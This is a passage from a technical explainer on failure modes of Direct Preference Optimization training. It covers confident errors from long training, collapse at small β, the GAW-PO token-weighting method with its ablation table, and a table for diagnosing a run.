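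The length of training mattered much more. In a longer run, the number of confident errors rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. The starting model mattered too. With the supervised Tülu 3 model based on Llama 3.1, the rate of confident errors was only 0.46% after one epoch of DPO and 0.59% after two.

Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss's lack of a finite optimum for pairs with a single label, the weakness that Azar and colleagues had identified. Their remedy replaces the margin βΔ with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

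M_max = M_0 · exp(−γ · H / log V)

H is the entropy of the reference's prediction for the first token, which measures its uncertainty. V is the vocabulary size, and M_0 and γ are settings. A pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches the ceiling, which is lower when the reference's prediction is more uncertain. After eight epochs, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than DPO. After one epoch, it made 1,591, only 39 fewer than DPO, so most users could get nearly the same benefit by training for one epoch instead of eight.

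They also state that the ceiling works independently of β, since the error rate stayed between 7.15% and 7.18% at all three values. The formula doesn't support this, because the ceiling applies to βΔ. Halving β doubles the log-ratio gap that the ceiling permits, so a low β could still allow a large movement in longer training.

The problem is difficult to fix after training. Self-correction, voting among several samples, prompts that ask for caution, and two other methods each removed at most 8.3% of the confident errors, and some also lost many correct answers.

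### Collapse at small β

When β is too low, DPO can destroy a model's abilities, as it did to Olmo 3 at β = 0.002 in a sweep by Dutulescu and colleagues. They attribute part of the damage to DPO penalizing correct tokens in rejected responses. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain one wrong digit among 200 correct tokens, but DPO lowers the probability of every token.

A moderate β soon weakens DPO's push to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1, the push on a pair has halved by the time the gap reaches 11 nats. At β = 0.002, that takes about 550 nats, and by then the model may have lost much of its ability in arithmetic, formatting and grammar.

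Their method, GAW-PO, gives each rejected token a weight that reduces its penalty. Before training, it computes the gradient that would make that token more likely and compares it with two others, the gradient for the chosen response in the same pair and the average gradient for all chosen responses. If the token's gradient points the same way as either of them, lowering the token's probability would also damage behaviour that the data favours. The score s_t is the larger of the two dot products, and the weight is

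w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|)

where the maximum is over the tokens of that rejected response. The program multiplies each rejected token's log-ratio by its weight and otherwise runs DPO as usual.

In one example, the prompt asked for only a JSON array. The rejected response began with a code fence, which got a high weight because it broke the instruction, while the drug names the response copied correctly got low weights. In another example, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. These examples are hand-picked, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

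Dividing the dot products by the largest one caps every weight at σ(1), or about 0.73, so even the worst token gets a weaker penalty than under DPO. The average weight was 0.489. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore tested whether a weaker penalty alone would be enough, using β = 0.002 for every version.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
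| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 |

The starting model averaged 39.86, so a uniform weight of about a half accounts for roughly three quarters of GAW-PO's gain. More than half of the remaining difference comes from HumanEval+. Choosing tokens carefully seems to matter most for code, where a rejected program may be almost entirely correct.

A uniform weight probably works because it also counteracts likelihood displacement. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 10 nats, DPO's margin stays the same. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, the margin falls by 5.1β and the loss rises, which penalizes the policy for lowering both. Adding a uniform weight takes almost no compute, whereas computing GAW-PO's weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although they can be reused.

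Of the failures in DPO training, β prevents collapse most directly, although Hiss and colleagues' experiment suggests that even a β of 0.1 can be too small when the labels are noisy.

### Diagnosing a run

In the table below, log-ratios are logged rewards divided by β, while KL divergence and response length come from freshly sampled responses.

| Symptom | Log signal | Likely cause | First remedy |
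|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses less, or gives answers opposite to the chosen ones | Chosen log-ratio falls while the margin grows | Likelihood displacement from pairs with similar responses | Remove those pairs, or add a likelihood term if data is scarce |
| Response quality falls after an early peak | KL divergence keeps rising while the training loss improves | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then try a larger β |
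| Responses get longer but no better | Sampled length rises while the length-controlled win rate is flat | Length bias in the preference pairs | Balance the lengths of chosen and rejected responses |
| Wrong answers come with near-certainty | Margins keep growing and evaluation loss rises after the first epoch | Too many passes over the same labels | Train for fewer epochs |
| Text becomes repetitive or broken, or code and mathematics scores collapse | Both log-ratios fall by hundreds of nats | β too small for the learning rate, with heavy penalties on correct tokens | Raise β or lower the learning rate |
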